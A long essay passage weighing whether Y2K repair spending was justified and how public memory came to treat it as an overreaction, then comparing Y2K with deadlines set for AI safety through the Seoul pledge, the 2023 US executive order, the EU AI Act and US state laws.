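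### When it pays to repair in advance

Whether to repair a system before it fails depends on four quantities. Let C be the cost of repairing it in advance, p the chance that it will fail if left alone, R the cost of repairing it after it fails, and L the loss while it is out of order. Repairing in advance costs C for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the system keeps working and R + L if it fails, so on average it costs p × (R + L). Advance repair is cheaper when

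C < p × (R + L)

The figures below are illustrative and describe no real system.

| | Internal office system | System the whole business depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Advance repair, C | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of failure, p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later repair, R | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss meanwhile, L | $20,000 | $50 million |
| Average cost of waiting, p × (R + L) | $30,000 | about $25 million |
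| Cheaper choice | Wait | Repair |

Repair after a failure (R) costs less than repair in advance (C) because the failure shows the programmer where to look, which saves much of the search. The office system is not worth repairing in advance even if it is certain to fail, since the failure would cost only $60,000. The vital system is worth repairing in advance even if its chance of failure is as low as 0.2 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the better choice switches to repair in advance when the loss L reaches $160,000.

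This explains how the same fault could justify a bank's program and make a small publisher's pointless. Logan said that complaining about Y2K spending was like regretting a fire premium because the house had not burned down, and Guenier used the same image. But as the publisher's case shows, a premium can be too high for the house it covers. Guenier partly conceded this when he wrote that perhaps companies had spent too much, though he thought they could not have known it at the time. He noted that insurers, whose business is pricing risk, had refused to cover Y2K except on nearly impossible terms.

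The rule assumes that the repair works and that the owner notices a failure. If a repair leaves a chance q of failure, because it misses a fault or introduces a new one, p − q should replace p, which makes advance repair less attractive. If a failure goes unnoticed, as in the nine hospitals, L keeps growing until someone sees it.

It also assumes that repair can start as soon as a system fails, which may not be true if many fail on the same day. Suppose that 200 firms have the office system above and half of the systems fail. One team takes two days to repair a system, and each firm loses $10,000 a day, which gives the $20,000 loss in the table. If the failures are spread over a year, every firm gets a team at once. If all 100 happen on 1 January and there are only ten teams, the last firms are out of action for 20 days and the average firm for 11, so the average L rises to $110,000. If the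 teams also double their prices, R rises to $80,000. The average cost of waiting is now 0.5 × $190,000 = $95,000, just short of the cost of advance repair. A firm's loss might also be higher than usual because its suppliers and its bank have failures too. Backup sites worked badly in September 2001 for a similar reason, because many firms needed them at the same time.

Each firm that repairs early shortens the repair queue for the others. So a small firm could safely wait in 2000 partly because large organizations had not, and the good results of unprepared firms do not show what would have happened if no one had prepared. Quiggin argued that failures in accounting systems would be spread over months rather than concentrated on a single day, because these systems use past and future dates. Gartner's forecast also spread out those failures, but it showed a spike at the rollover for embedded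 systems, which usually read only the current date. A quiet 1999 was therefore reassuring about accounting systems but much less so about control systems.

His evidence also came too late to save most of the money. He thought the case for stopping was strong early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year. By IDC's figures, American organizations spent only about a quarter of their total in 1999, so stopping on 1 January of that year would have saved them no more than that.

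### What the comparison settles

Small organizations and owners of simple systems could mostly have waited, if someone else had a repair ready. Most embedded chips needed no attention, although nobody could be sure of that before testing. Quiggin's comparison is sound on these points, and it applies to much of the checking that people did in 1999 for fear of blame.

The comparison cannot settle whether the large programs were worth their cost, because it includes no large organization that did nothing. Guenier knew of none that had examined the problem and decided to ignore it. He estimated that Britain's 100 largest businesses spent about £6 billion over three years, out of more than £20 billion for the country, so much of the money went to organizations with no unprepared counterpart. The engineers' test results are the best substitute, and they favor repair, but they do not show whether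 a bank could have done the job for half as much. Koskinen said no bank he knew believed it could have.

Judging whether the money was wasted would require each organization's test logs, showing what each fault would have stopped and for how long. It would also require knowing how much was spent on critical systems and how much on others, and the cost of each fault that owners left unfixed until it caused a failure. Some of this information existed. The card companies knew which merchants had not upgraded, and Medicare's contractors knew which providers had sent bad dates. Federal agencies had tested thousands of systems, and Congress could have made them hand over the results in return for the $3.35 billion in emergency money. Data from private companies was harder to get, since the government could not make them report even the failures of January 2000.

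## How Y2K came to be remembered as an overreaction, and what that memory does

Nobody brought that information together, so people have mostly judged the Y2K effort from memory, and their judgment has changed a great deal. On 2 January 2000, CBS News telephoned 707 American adults and asked why there had been so few problems. Some 63 percent credited the time and effort spent on repairs, and 32 percent said the problems had not been serious to begin with. In January 2024, the polling company YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over a similar question, and 68 percent called Y2K an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources. Only 14 percent thought people had effectively managed a serious one.

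The two polls are not strictly comparable. YouGov's options combined the size of the danger with the value of the spending, so people who thought the danger was exaggerated but the repairs were useful had no good answer. YouGov also used an opt-in panel, and its youngest respondents were about five in 1999. Still, opinion went from two to one in favor of the repairs to almost five to one against, and wording is unlikely to explain all of that. The quiet New Year cannot explain it either, because CBS called after it had passed and people changed their minds later.

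### The first weeks of 2000

The complaints began at once. According to Slashdot's *Apocalypse Not*, the New York Times asked whether people had overstated the threat or whether hundreds of billions of dollars had averted a catastrophe. Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* described people who praised the effort and others who called it hype and a sign of corporate greed. In Britain, *Hoteliers angry over millennium bug hype* (Bozec, 2000) reported that the manager of the 95-room Lanesborough hotel had spent almost £500,000 preparing, roughly £5,000 a room. He called the warnings a con and wanted a national investigation. The manager of an eight-room hotel in Scotland had done nothing and had no trouble.

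On 25 January the British MP Andrew Robathan asked the minister in charge, Margaret Beckett, whether the money had been good value, and followed up with "what bug?" According to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, she replied that the Benefits Agency had said it could not have gone on paying benefits without the repairs, and that the supermarkets Sainsbury and Tesco had said their operations would have collapsed. She also argued that the program had cost slightly less than expected and had used existing budgets, which showed good budgeting but not that the program was necessary.

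Britain did publish its own report in April, *Modernising Government in Action*, on the benefits and lessons of the work. Beckett told Parliament the same day that the program had been "an outstanding success", according to Hansard. But the government was reviewing its own program. Phillimore and Davison (2002) noted in *A precautionary tale* how little people had discussed whether the spending was justified. The usual answer was that it had been worth it "just to be on the safe side". Quiggin made the same complaint about Australia and the United States. Without an independent evaluation, defenders of the work had to rely on the word of the people who had done it, while critics could point out that almost nothing happened when the date changed.

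There were also real failures. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* listed faults in nuclear power stations, heart-monitoring machines and American intelligence satellites, and argued that any of them would have been big news in another week. They looked trivial because people had been told to expect a catastrophe.

### Which predictions people remember

People had many imagined catastrophes to remember from the years before 2000. In *‘Party Over, Oops, Out of Time’*, an essay written in late 2001, Philip and Harpold counted nearly a dozen novels and half a dozen films about Y2K released in the United States between 1997 and 1999. Christian publishers brought out dozens of books linking the bug to the end of the world, and some churches sold packages of preserved food, water purifiers and generators. Less than two years after the date, people already remembered Y2K as a brief interruption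 that came to nothing, and Philip and Harpold thought many readers would need reminding what the fuss had been about.

Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology at Purdue University, argues that the public remembers these warnings and has forgotten what the experts were saying. He told NPR in December 2024 that by the start of 1999, programmers and officials were describing Y2K as no worse than a bump in the road. But programmers working at their desks made a less exciting story than the end of the world. In *Looking back at Y2K from the Trump era*, the journalist Cringely (2020) recalled that when the American broadcaster PBS asked him for a television special in 1999, its producers expected it to cover everything that would go wrong. He found that the repairs were going well and that systems depended on one another less than he had thought.

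Polls taken at the time suggest that the calmer message reached most people. Gallup (1999) found that the share of Americans who had heard a great deal about Y2K rose from 39 percent in December 1998 to 67 percent a year later, while the share expecting major problems fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. These figures depend on how the question was worded. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* reported that 37 percent thought major disruption likely when asked in different words on 28 December, though few of them thought it very likely.

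Comparing these polls with YouGov's shows how memory has changed.

| | At the time | As remembered in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People who were very or somewhat concerned | 56 percent in December 1998 and 29 percent in December 1999 (Gallup) | 32 percent say they were, but 72 percent say most other people were |
| People who stocked up | About 25 percent, on food or water (CBS News) | 7 percent, on supplies |
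| People who thought there would be, or had been, no problems | 21 percent in December 1999 (Gallup) | 52 percent say there were no major or minor disruptions |

People remember their own level of concern fairly accurately, at least for the last weeks of 1999, but they remember the public as more frightened than Gallup found it that December. Many also seem to have forgotten stocking up on food, although some of YouGov's respondents were children at the time and may never have known what their parents bought. Respondents who remembered others as very concerned were more likely than other respondents to say that the country had worried too much. Anyone who remembers a panic and then a night when nothing happened will naturally conclude that people overreacted.

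### Later retellings

In *Separating Hype from Reality*, part of a 2005 public radio documentary, Winter interviewed David Eddy, the programmer widely credited with coining the term "Y2K". Eddy was willing to bet that most people outside the business would call Y2K a hoax. John Koskinen, who had led the federal effort, told Winter that the only way to be a hero would have been for "half the world to stop" and for somebody to restart it. Another programmer told Uenuma (2019), in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, that his reward for a five-year project had been lunch and a pen.

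Most retellings since then have either dismissed Y2K as hype or, usually around the anniversaries, defended the programmers. In 2009 Newsweek put Y2K on a list of the decade's overblown fears, and Kottke wrote in his essay for that list, *Y2K, no big deal*, that the biggest story about the bug was that nothing happened. A timeline in the Homeland Security Digital Library, an American collection for people who work on emergencies, describes the world entering 2000 "with no mishaps" after programmers had profited from the hype. In fact, the Defense Department lost its satellite processing that night. In a Newsday article for the twentieth anniversary, Loeb traced the hoax story to two mistaken beliefs, that nothing went wrong and that the absence of disasters abroad proved there had been no danger.

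Some writers describe Y2K both as an overreaction and as a success of planning. For the twenty-fifth anniversary, NPR's *Y2K seems like a joke now, but in 1999 people were really freaking out* reported that the problem "didn't live up to the hype", and later in the article that the planning had paid off, so a reader could come away believing either version. It covers drills at power companies, tests of air traffic control, a bank, neighborhood preparedness groups, and a California programmer who had bought a generator and a year's supply of dried food.

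Two decades of articles defending the programmers have evidently not persuaded most Americans. The public heard the warnings and then saw January 1, 2000 pass normally, without seeing the faults that the programmers had found and fixed.

### Why a quiet day proves little

Successful prevention can make a threat look as if it had never been serious, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, an uneventful day should do little to change anyone's mind.

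Suppose an observer in 1999 thinks it equally likely that Y2K is a serious threat, which people are repairing, and that it is a minor one. If the threat is serious and the repairs are good, the chance of a quiet rollover might be 0.9. If the threat is minor, a quiet rollover is certain, so its chance is 1. After a quiet rollover, the chance that the threat had been serious is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47

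The observer should move from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Both explanations predicted a quiet night, so the quiet night barely distinguishes them.

The quiet rollover is much stronger evidence about a different claim, that civilization would collapse whatever the programmers did. If that were true, the chance of a quiet rollover would be very low, say 5 percent. Someone who began by thinking collapse and a minor threat equally likely should lower the chance of collapse from 50 percent to about 5 percent. January 2000 was therefore good evidence against the survival guides and almost no evidence against the engineers' warnings. But people who remember only the survival guides will think it refuted everyone who had given a warning. This may be why the overreaction story seems so obvious to people who have never looked into it.

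Places that did little to prepare offer better evidence, because a serious threat should have caused trouble there. How much better depends on how similar they were to the places that prepared. The probabilities below are again illustrative.

| What the observer learns | Chance of this if the threat was serious | Chance of this if it was minor | Resulting belief that it was serious |
|---|---|---|---|
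| Places that made repairs had a quiet night | 0.9 | 1 | 47 percent |
| Places that did little also had a quiet night, and they depended on similar computers | 0.2 | 0.95 | 16 percent |
| Places that did little also had a quiet night, but they had fewer computers or used other people's repairs | 0.7 | 0.95 | 40 percent |

The last two rows both start from the 47 percent in the first and use the same fact, that Italy and Eastern Europe were quiet. They differ only in how surprising that fact would have been if the danger was real. So Quiggin and his critics mostly disagreed about whether the chance in the second column should be nearer 0.2 or 0.7. More evidence about New Year's Eve in New York or London would not have settled that disagreement.

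Farhad Manjoo, then a technology columnist at Slate, told the radio program On the Media on the tenth anniversary of the date change that averting a disaster leaves no record that the problem was real. He was right that the outcome left no such record, but the repair work could have. When Chrysler set its clocks forward as a test, its security system locked everyone in, and somebody could have published that result with thousands like it. Nobody published such a collection, so the uneventful night became the best-known evidence.

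### Does the memory weaken later prevention?

Some writers almost immediately used Y2K to cast doubt on other warnings. Wood (2000), in a newspaper column dated 16 January, reassured readers worried by experts' predictions of trouble by reminding them of the forecasts about the bug. Times Higher Education's *Time to speak up against the doom merchants* argued that environmentalists' predictions were vague and open-ended, whereas the Y2K panic "had a deadline" and so everyone could see it fail. The date that got managers to act in 1998 also fixed the moment when the warning would look false, while warnings about the climate or an epidemic have no such moment. The people who used fixed dates do not seem to have considered this drawback.

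Michael Mandel, the chief economist of Business Week, worried in 2005 that people would dismiss the next big warning as hype. Manjoo had the same fear about global warming and the 2009 influenza pandemic. Both predictions are plausible, but no published study appears to have measured whether remembering Y2K makes people less willing to pay for prevention. YouGov didn't ask about other risks, but it found that more Americans approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled Y2K, even though most thought time and resources had been wasted. This suggests that Americans remember the Y2K effort less harshly than the 68 percent figure implies.

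The best related evidence concerns natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US counties' votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians who want votes therefore have more reason to spend on relief after a disaster than on preparedness before one.

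This evidence bears on Y2K only indirectly. Healy and Malhotra measured what voters rewarded, and voters can overlook a grant for strengthening a levee without remembering a false alarm. If voters ignore prevention anyway, Y2K may have added little to the problem. Their study also covered spending that most voters probably never heard about, whereas Y2K was widely known. In the CBS poll of 2 January 2000, most Americans thought the Y2K effort worthwhile. In the same poll, 59 percent credited government precautions for the absence of terrorist attacks over the New Year, while 32 percent thought the threat had not been serious. So people do give credit for prevention when they know about it and it is recent. But the credit fades, and the next threat may be ten or twenty years away.

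The 2009 influenza pandemic might have provided a second test. It turned out milder than many officials had feared, and in June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from across the continent, complained of wasted public money and unjustified scares. But a complaint by politicians does not show that the public became less willing to pay for pandemic preparedness, and no study appears to have measured this. A survey experiment could cheaply test how people's view of Y2K affects their support for spending on other risks. Researchers would describe Y2K to one group as a false alarm and to another as a disaster that programmers had prevented, and would not mention it to a third. They would then ask all three groups how much to spend on preparing for some other risk.

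Phillimore and Davison drew the opposite lesson from the one Mandel feared. They saw Y2K as an unexpected example of the precautionary principle, the idea of acting against a danger before scientists are certain how big it is. Companies and governments that routinely opposed precautions against global warming had championed precautions against the bug. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, by contrast, criticizes the response to the bug as a product of exaggerated uncertainty that left people feeling less secure. A blogger wrote in fourcultures' *That was the Y2K that wasn't* that people have used the same outcome both to vindicate the principle and to attack it.

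If companies took precautions against Y2K but resisted them on climate, their memory of past alarms was probably not the deciding factor. Quiggin's account of blame suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a bank that ignored Y2K risked its own systems and lawsuits, while most of the damage from a power plant's emissions falls on other people. Manjoo added that fixing computers did not require anyone to change how they lived. Such interests could easily outweigh memories of 1999, which is another reason to doubt that the overreaction story has done as much harm as its critics fear.

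### Y2K as a comparison for AI

The memory of Y2K as an overreaction is now part of the argument about AI. In *Do I Worry about AI?* (March 2026), Noll listed Y2K with virtual reality and the metaverse among developments that were supposed to change everything, and said that what worried him was people's readiness to scare themselves. Between August and November, several commentators made the comparison between Y2K and AI central to their arguments.

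Writing from the political left in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, Willies (2026) accepted that the bug was real but thought commercial interests had inflated the fear of it, and that executives were now using fear of AI to justify layoffs, deregulation and enormous investment. From the right, Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package*, suggested that somebody had planned the current panic in advance, but conceded there was "no direct proof". In a second article on the same day, Strom described talk of AI doom as a way for the leading companies to form a cartel. He still thought AI was dangerous in other ways, above all as a tool for controlling information. In November, Smith (2026), in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, also compared the two scares and called for modernizing, "but safely".

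The most useful part of this argument is that consultants profited from Y2K and so had a reason to exaggerate the danger. But their motive did not make the faults imaginary. A manager who distrusted a consultant could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened. A sales motive is a good reason to ask for such a test, but it cannot replace one. Nobody has an equally simple test for most of the dangers that people fear from AI.

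The comparison also gets the alarmists wrong. By 1999 the people closest to the Y2K work were calm, and the loudest alarm came from outsiders. In his 2026 essay, Loeb observed that technology executives and financiers now openly discuss the worst scenarios, including human extinction. If insiders are raising the alarm, then a story about ignorant outsiders who frightened themselves does not fit AI. Strom's cartel theory is meant to explain why insiders would do this, but it needs evidence about the companies, and Y2K provides none. The comparison also depends on Y2K having been a false alarm, which was true of most embedded chips and many small offices but not of the large systems that banks and governments depended on.

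People who fear AI sometimes also remember Y2K as an overreaction. In late 2023, the columnist Peggy Noonan wrote in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real* that people should treat AI "as if this is Y2K, only real".

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a forum post by a specialist in programming tools, instead treats Y2K as a rare case in which the world cooperated to prevent a disaster. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The post draws on Thomas's lecture and gives several reasons why the response to COVID-19 was different. Specialists could do most of the Y2K repairs, while COVID required something from everyone. Y2K repairs lasted, with no new variants to undo them, and the job had an end date. The specialist thought the decisive factor must have been that anyone could change a computer's date and see what would happen if nothing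 was fixed. One commenter added that companies had about three years to hire people and adjust their budgets, whereas governments had about three weeks in March 2020.

The historical evidence supports this reading better than the one about a scare, but almost none of its reasons for success apply to AI. *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (Bryan, 2026) draws three contrasts. Y2K had a fixed date, while the danger from AI always seems to be five years away; nobody wanted the bug, but millions of people are working to make AI more powerful; and programmers knew how to fix a date field, but nobody knows how to fix alignment. The Y2K effort therefore cannot be copied as a whole. Of the specialist's reasons, the test is the one that people could most plausibly try to reproduce. Managers who had seen their own system fail did not need persuading that the threat was real, and they could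 have used their records to answer anyone who later called it a hoax.

Loeb argues that Y2K revealed how far societies had come to depend on computers that most people never saw, and on choices that a few people had made to save money. He leaves aside whether it was a triumph or a waste. Because the two-digit year had been an official standard, he wants people to ask which harmless-looking technical standards for AI might cause similar trouble in thirty years. He also wants them to ask whether those who refuse to use AI will end up relying on it anyway because their bank or telephone company does. In 1974 Bemer, who had given the first warnings about the date, wrote that people were "at the mercy of a system that must be fully operational". He wondered whether the United States might one day need a Human Protection Agency.

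The evidence supports this reading best, because it requires only that organizations depended on date-sensitive systems without knowing where those systems were, as the lack of federal inventories showed. It has two weaknesses. First, people in the 1990s also overestimated their dependence, as the elevators showed, so a list of places where AI is in use would have to be followed by tests of what happens when it stops. Second, such a list would not protect anyone from a danger that came from the AI itself rather than from its failure. Loeb may be right to suggest that attention to extreme scenarios can distract people from ordinary ones, but he accepts that Y2K cannot reveal whether AI will end the world.

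## Dates set for AI safety by pledge, order and law

Governments and companies have set dates for AI safety work by voluntary pledge, presidential order and law, even though nobody can set a clock forward, as Year 2000 testers did, to find out whether an AI system will become dangerous. Some of those dates passed more than a year ago, so it is possible to ask who set each one, who could move it, who checked compliance, whether people met it, and what was still in use a year later.

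### The Seoul pledge

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge, and *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* reproduces its text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it will look for severe dangers in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Each framework had to name the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments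 in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

The two governments assigned no one to check whether companies met the date, and a company that missed it risked only bad publicity. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added companies as signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when they signed, so the deadline led to at most nine new frameworks from the other seventeen companies. Several of the nine appeared in the week of the summit, and xAI published only a draft that week and a final version in August. Nine of seventeen is almost the same share as the 13 of 24 US agencies that met OMB's Y2K deadline of March 1999.

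The late agencies kept working because 1 January 2000 was still ahead, and by December 1999 nearly all their critical systems were ready. The AI companies that were late in February 2025 had no second deadline. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks that May, and METR still counted twelve in December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published nothing. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted that all three Chinese signatories were missing, but so were five companies from elsewhere.

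### What the frameworks promised, and how the promises changed

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

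The frameworks were strongest on who decides whether a model may go ahead, where ten of the twelve companies earned at least half marks. They were weakest on dangers nobody has listed yet. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Seven gave internal audit no role. Many important promises included phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Nvidia promised regular safety drills, the closest thing in the frameworks to the rehearsals that helped on Wall Street in 2001.

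The standard was demanding and came from SaferAI's own earlier work. The scores also measure what a company wrote, which may be better or worse than what it does. The most useful figure is that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. That figure does not depend on comparing AI with nuclear power. Much of the gap was in governance, such as a risk officer, an audit or a board committee, which companies can set up without new research.

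Continued revision of a company's framework is one sign of lasting capacity, but revisions can weaken a framework as well as strengthen it. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened earlier promises without explanation, and thought that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible change from a retreat. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review had found the leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols.

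Anthropic made the best-known change. It had published the first of these frameworks in 2023, committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only let less careful ones take the lead. That may be true, but the Seoul text asked each company separately for the same promise, and Anthropic could drop its version because it had written that version itself. The Seoul deadline required companies to publish a framework by a certain day but did nothing to hold them to its contents later.

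According to Voss, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after researchers rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the company's own framework. The pause cut off some business customers in the middle of their work. This is better evidence of lasting capacity than any score, because a policy first written in 2023 cost the company money in 2026. But OpenAI had that policy before Seoul, so the pause cannot be credited to the Seoul date.

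The voluntary commitments on AI safety that companies made to the White House from July 2023 had no due date, which allows a rough comparison with the later Seoul pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the sixteen companies that signed. The top six, all with at least 66 percent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on carrying out such commitments. Companies that signed first generally did better, although the next group had also had more than fifteen months. The study attributed this to the commitments already fitting the first group's business. The same is probably true of the Seoul pledge, where three companies had done the work before anyone set a deadline.

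### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, most due within a year. They had to appoint chief AI officers, write guidance and report on risks to critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department had to require companies training the largest models to report on their safety tests. The agencies could not move these deadlines, though the president could.

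The White House tracked progress through the agencies' own reports and announced after a year that the agencies had completed every task on schedule. GAO found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it examined. No part of the federal Y2K program did as well at meeting its intermediate dates.

The kind of task partly explains that. An agency can publish a report or appoint an officer by a given day if it wants to, and anyone can see whether it has. None of these tasks required anyone to show that an AI system had become safer. Horn's report cards at least counted repaired systems, which an auditor could test.

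President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. Most of the parts that survived did not depend on the order alone. In April 2025 OMB replaced the rules for agencies' own use of AI but kept the chief AI officers and the regular inventories of AI uses, which Congress had required in a 2022 law. The companies' duty to report depended on the order and ended with it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

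The deadlines got the work done but did not by themselves make the capacity last. Agencies met about a hundred of them, and then one signature removed the reason for most of the work. Similarly, agencies made inventories for Y2K, but the duty to keep one became permanent only when Congress wrote it into a security law.

### Two public institutes

The Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute in the same week as the order, to test advanced models and write guidance on testing them. The institute outlasted the order. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the companies' main contact in government for voluntary testing.

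Britain had started earlier in 2023, with a task force that became its own AI Safety Institute in November. It too changed its name, becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Neither institute had a deadline for finishing its work, and both survived a change of governing party.

The British institute had far more money than the American one. The British task force began with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute put its budget at about £66 million a year. It had more than 100 technical staff by then, up from about 30 in May 2024. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual budget and about 0.3 percent of the $3.35 billion in emergency money that Congress had voted for Y2K.

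These figures come from 2024 and 2025, and two institutes are too few to prove much. Britain also had political reasons to invest, having hosted the first of the AI summits. Still, the comparison fits the checks for lasting capacity. A yearly budget and staff who can run their own tests are better evidence of that capacity than an office's name, which is easy to keep. The British institute was well ahead on both, although no law or deadline had forced its government to build it.

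### The European dates that moved

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do. Its duties begin in stages, and the strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge borrowers. *AI Act*, a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

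| Date | What begins | First set for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, and a transparency duty for some systems already on the market | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Every country should have a supervised program for testing AI | 2 August 2026 |
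| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems by use, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The Union's lawmakers moved the last three dates through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The research service says the law was adopted on 29 May 2026, while *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) dates the Parliament's vote to June. Either way, companies could not be certain that the August date had been moved until about two months beforehand.

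The main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law, so companies can use the standards to work out what to do. The European Commission asked the two standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline, and the Commission's extension to August 2025 as well. The first standard, on how providers should manage quality, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development. Countries were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

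A late start on Y2K only left less time for testing, but in Europe the late standards also pushed back the final deadline. Even with the delay, companies have less time to apply most of the standards than originally planned. If the standards had come in April 2025, companies would have had about fifteen months to apply them before August 2026. In December 2026, most of the standards were still missing and less than a year remained before the new deadline.

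The rules for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, even though the Commission had not requested any standards for them. A code of practice took the standards' place. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show compliance by signing the code, and that signatories must give the Union's AI Office a safety framework. Some of the companies had written one for Seoul. By contrast, the date moved for the rules on uses such as hiring and lending, where there was no method to follow. The two cases differ in scale, since a few large companies make general-purpose models and a great many organizations use AI for hiring or lending.

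Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were relieved by the delay, though from August they still had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot. Raposo, a critic of the act's heavy demands, thought the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time". ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the policy professor Philip Haynes, describes a law that both made compliance simpler for small organizations and banned AI tools that produce sexual deepfakes without consent or images of child abuse.

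None of them measured whether companies slowed their preparations. A simple calculation suggests when they would. Suppose that a company can comply now for €1 million. If it waits and the date holds, a rushed job costs €1.5 million. If it waits and the legislators postpone the date again, it can do the work later for €0.8 million, because the rules will be clearer or lighter. Let q be the chance that the date holds. Preparing now is cheaper when

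1 < 1.5q + 0.8(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 0.29. The company can have serious doubts about the date and should still begin. Now suppose that the standards are missing, so that work done today will probably need another €0.4 million of changes when they appear. The left side becomes 1.4, and q must be above about 0.86. With these invented numbers, a company without standards should start only if it is nearly sure of the date. After one postponement few would be.

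The missing standards therefore probably harmed early preparation more than the postponement did. If so, keeping the old date would not have helped much, because companies would have had to comply with rules that nobody had yet turned into instructions, and many would have spent money on the wrong things.

### The American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law starts the same year. All three laws give companies recurring duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three and calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

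| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, then review and update it every year | Large developers publish one and register with the state |
| New or modified model | Transparency report before release | Transparency report |
| Serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
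| Reported by | Brookings; Stelling and colleagues | Bot Mutiny; Chip Dispatch |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is the source for California's duties. The sources for New York's are Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and, for the fines, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and defines "large" developers as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

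These laws made a voluntary document a legal requirement, which may be the most lasting result of the Seoul pledge. In California a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to write a vague one. Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. California did address one of their complaints. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so there is at least a public record if it weakens its commitments.

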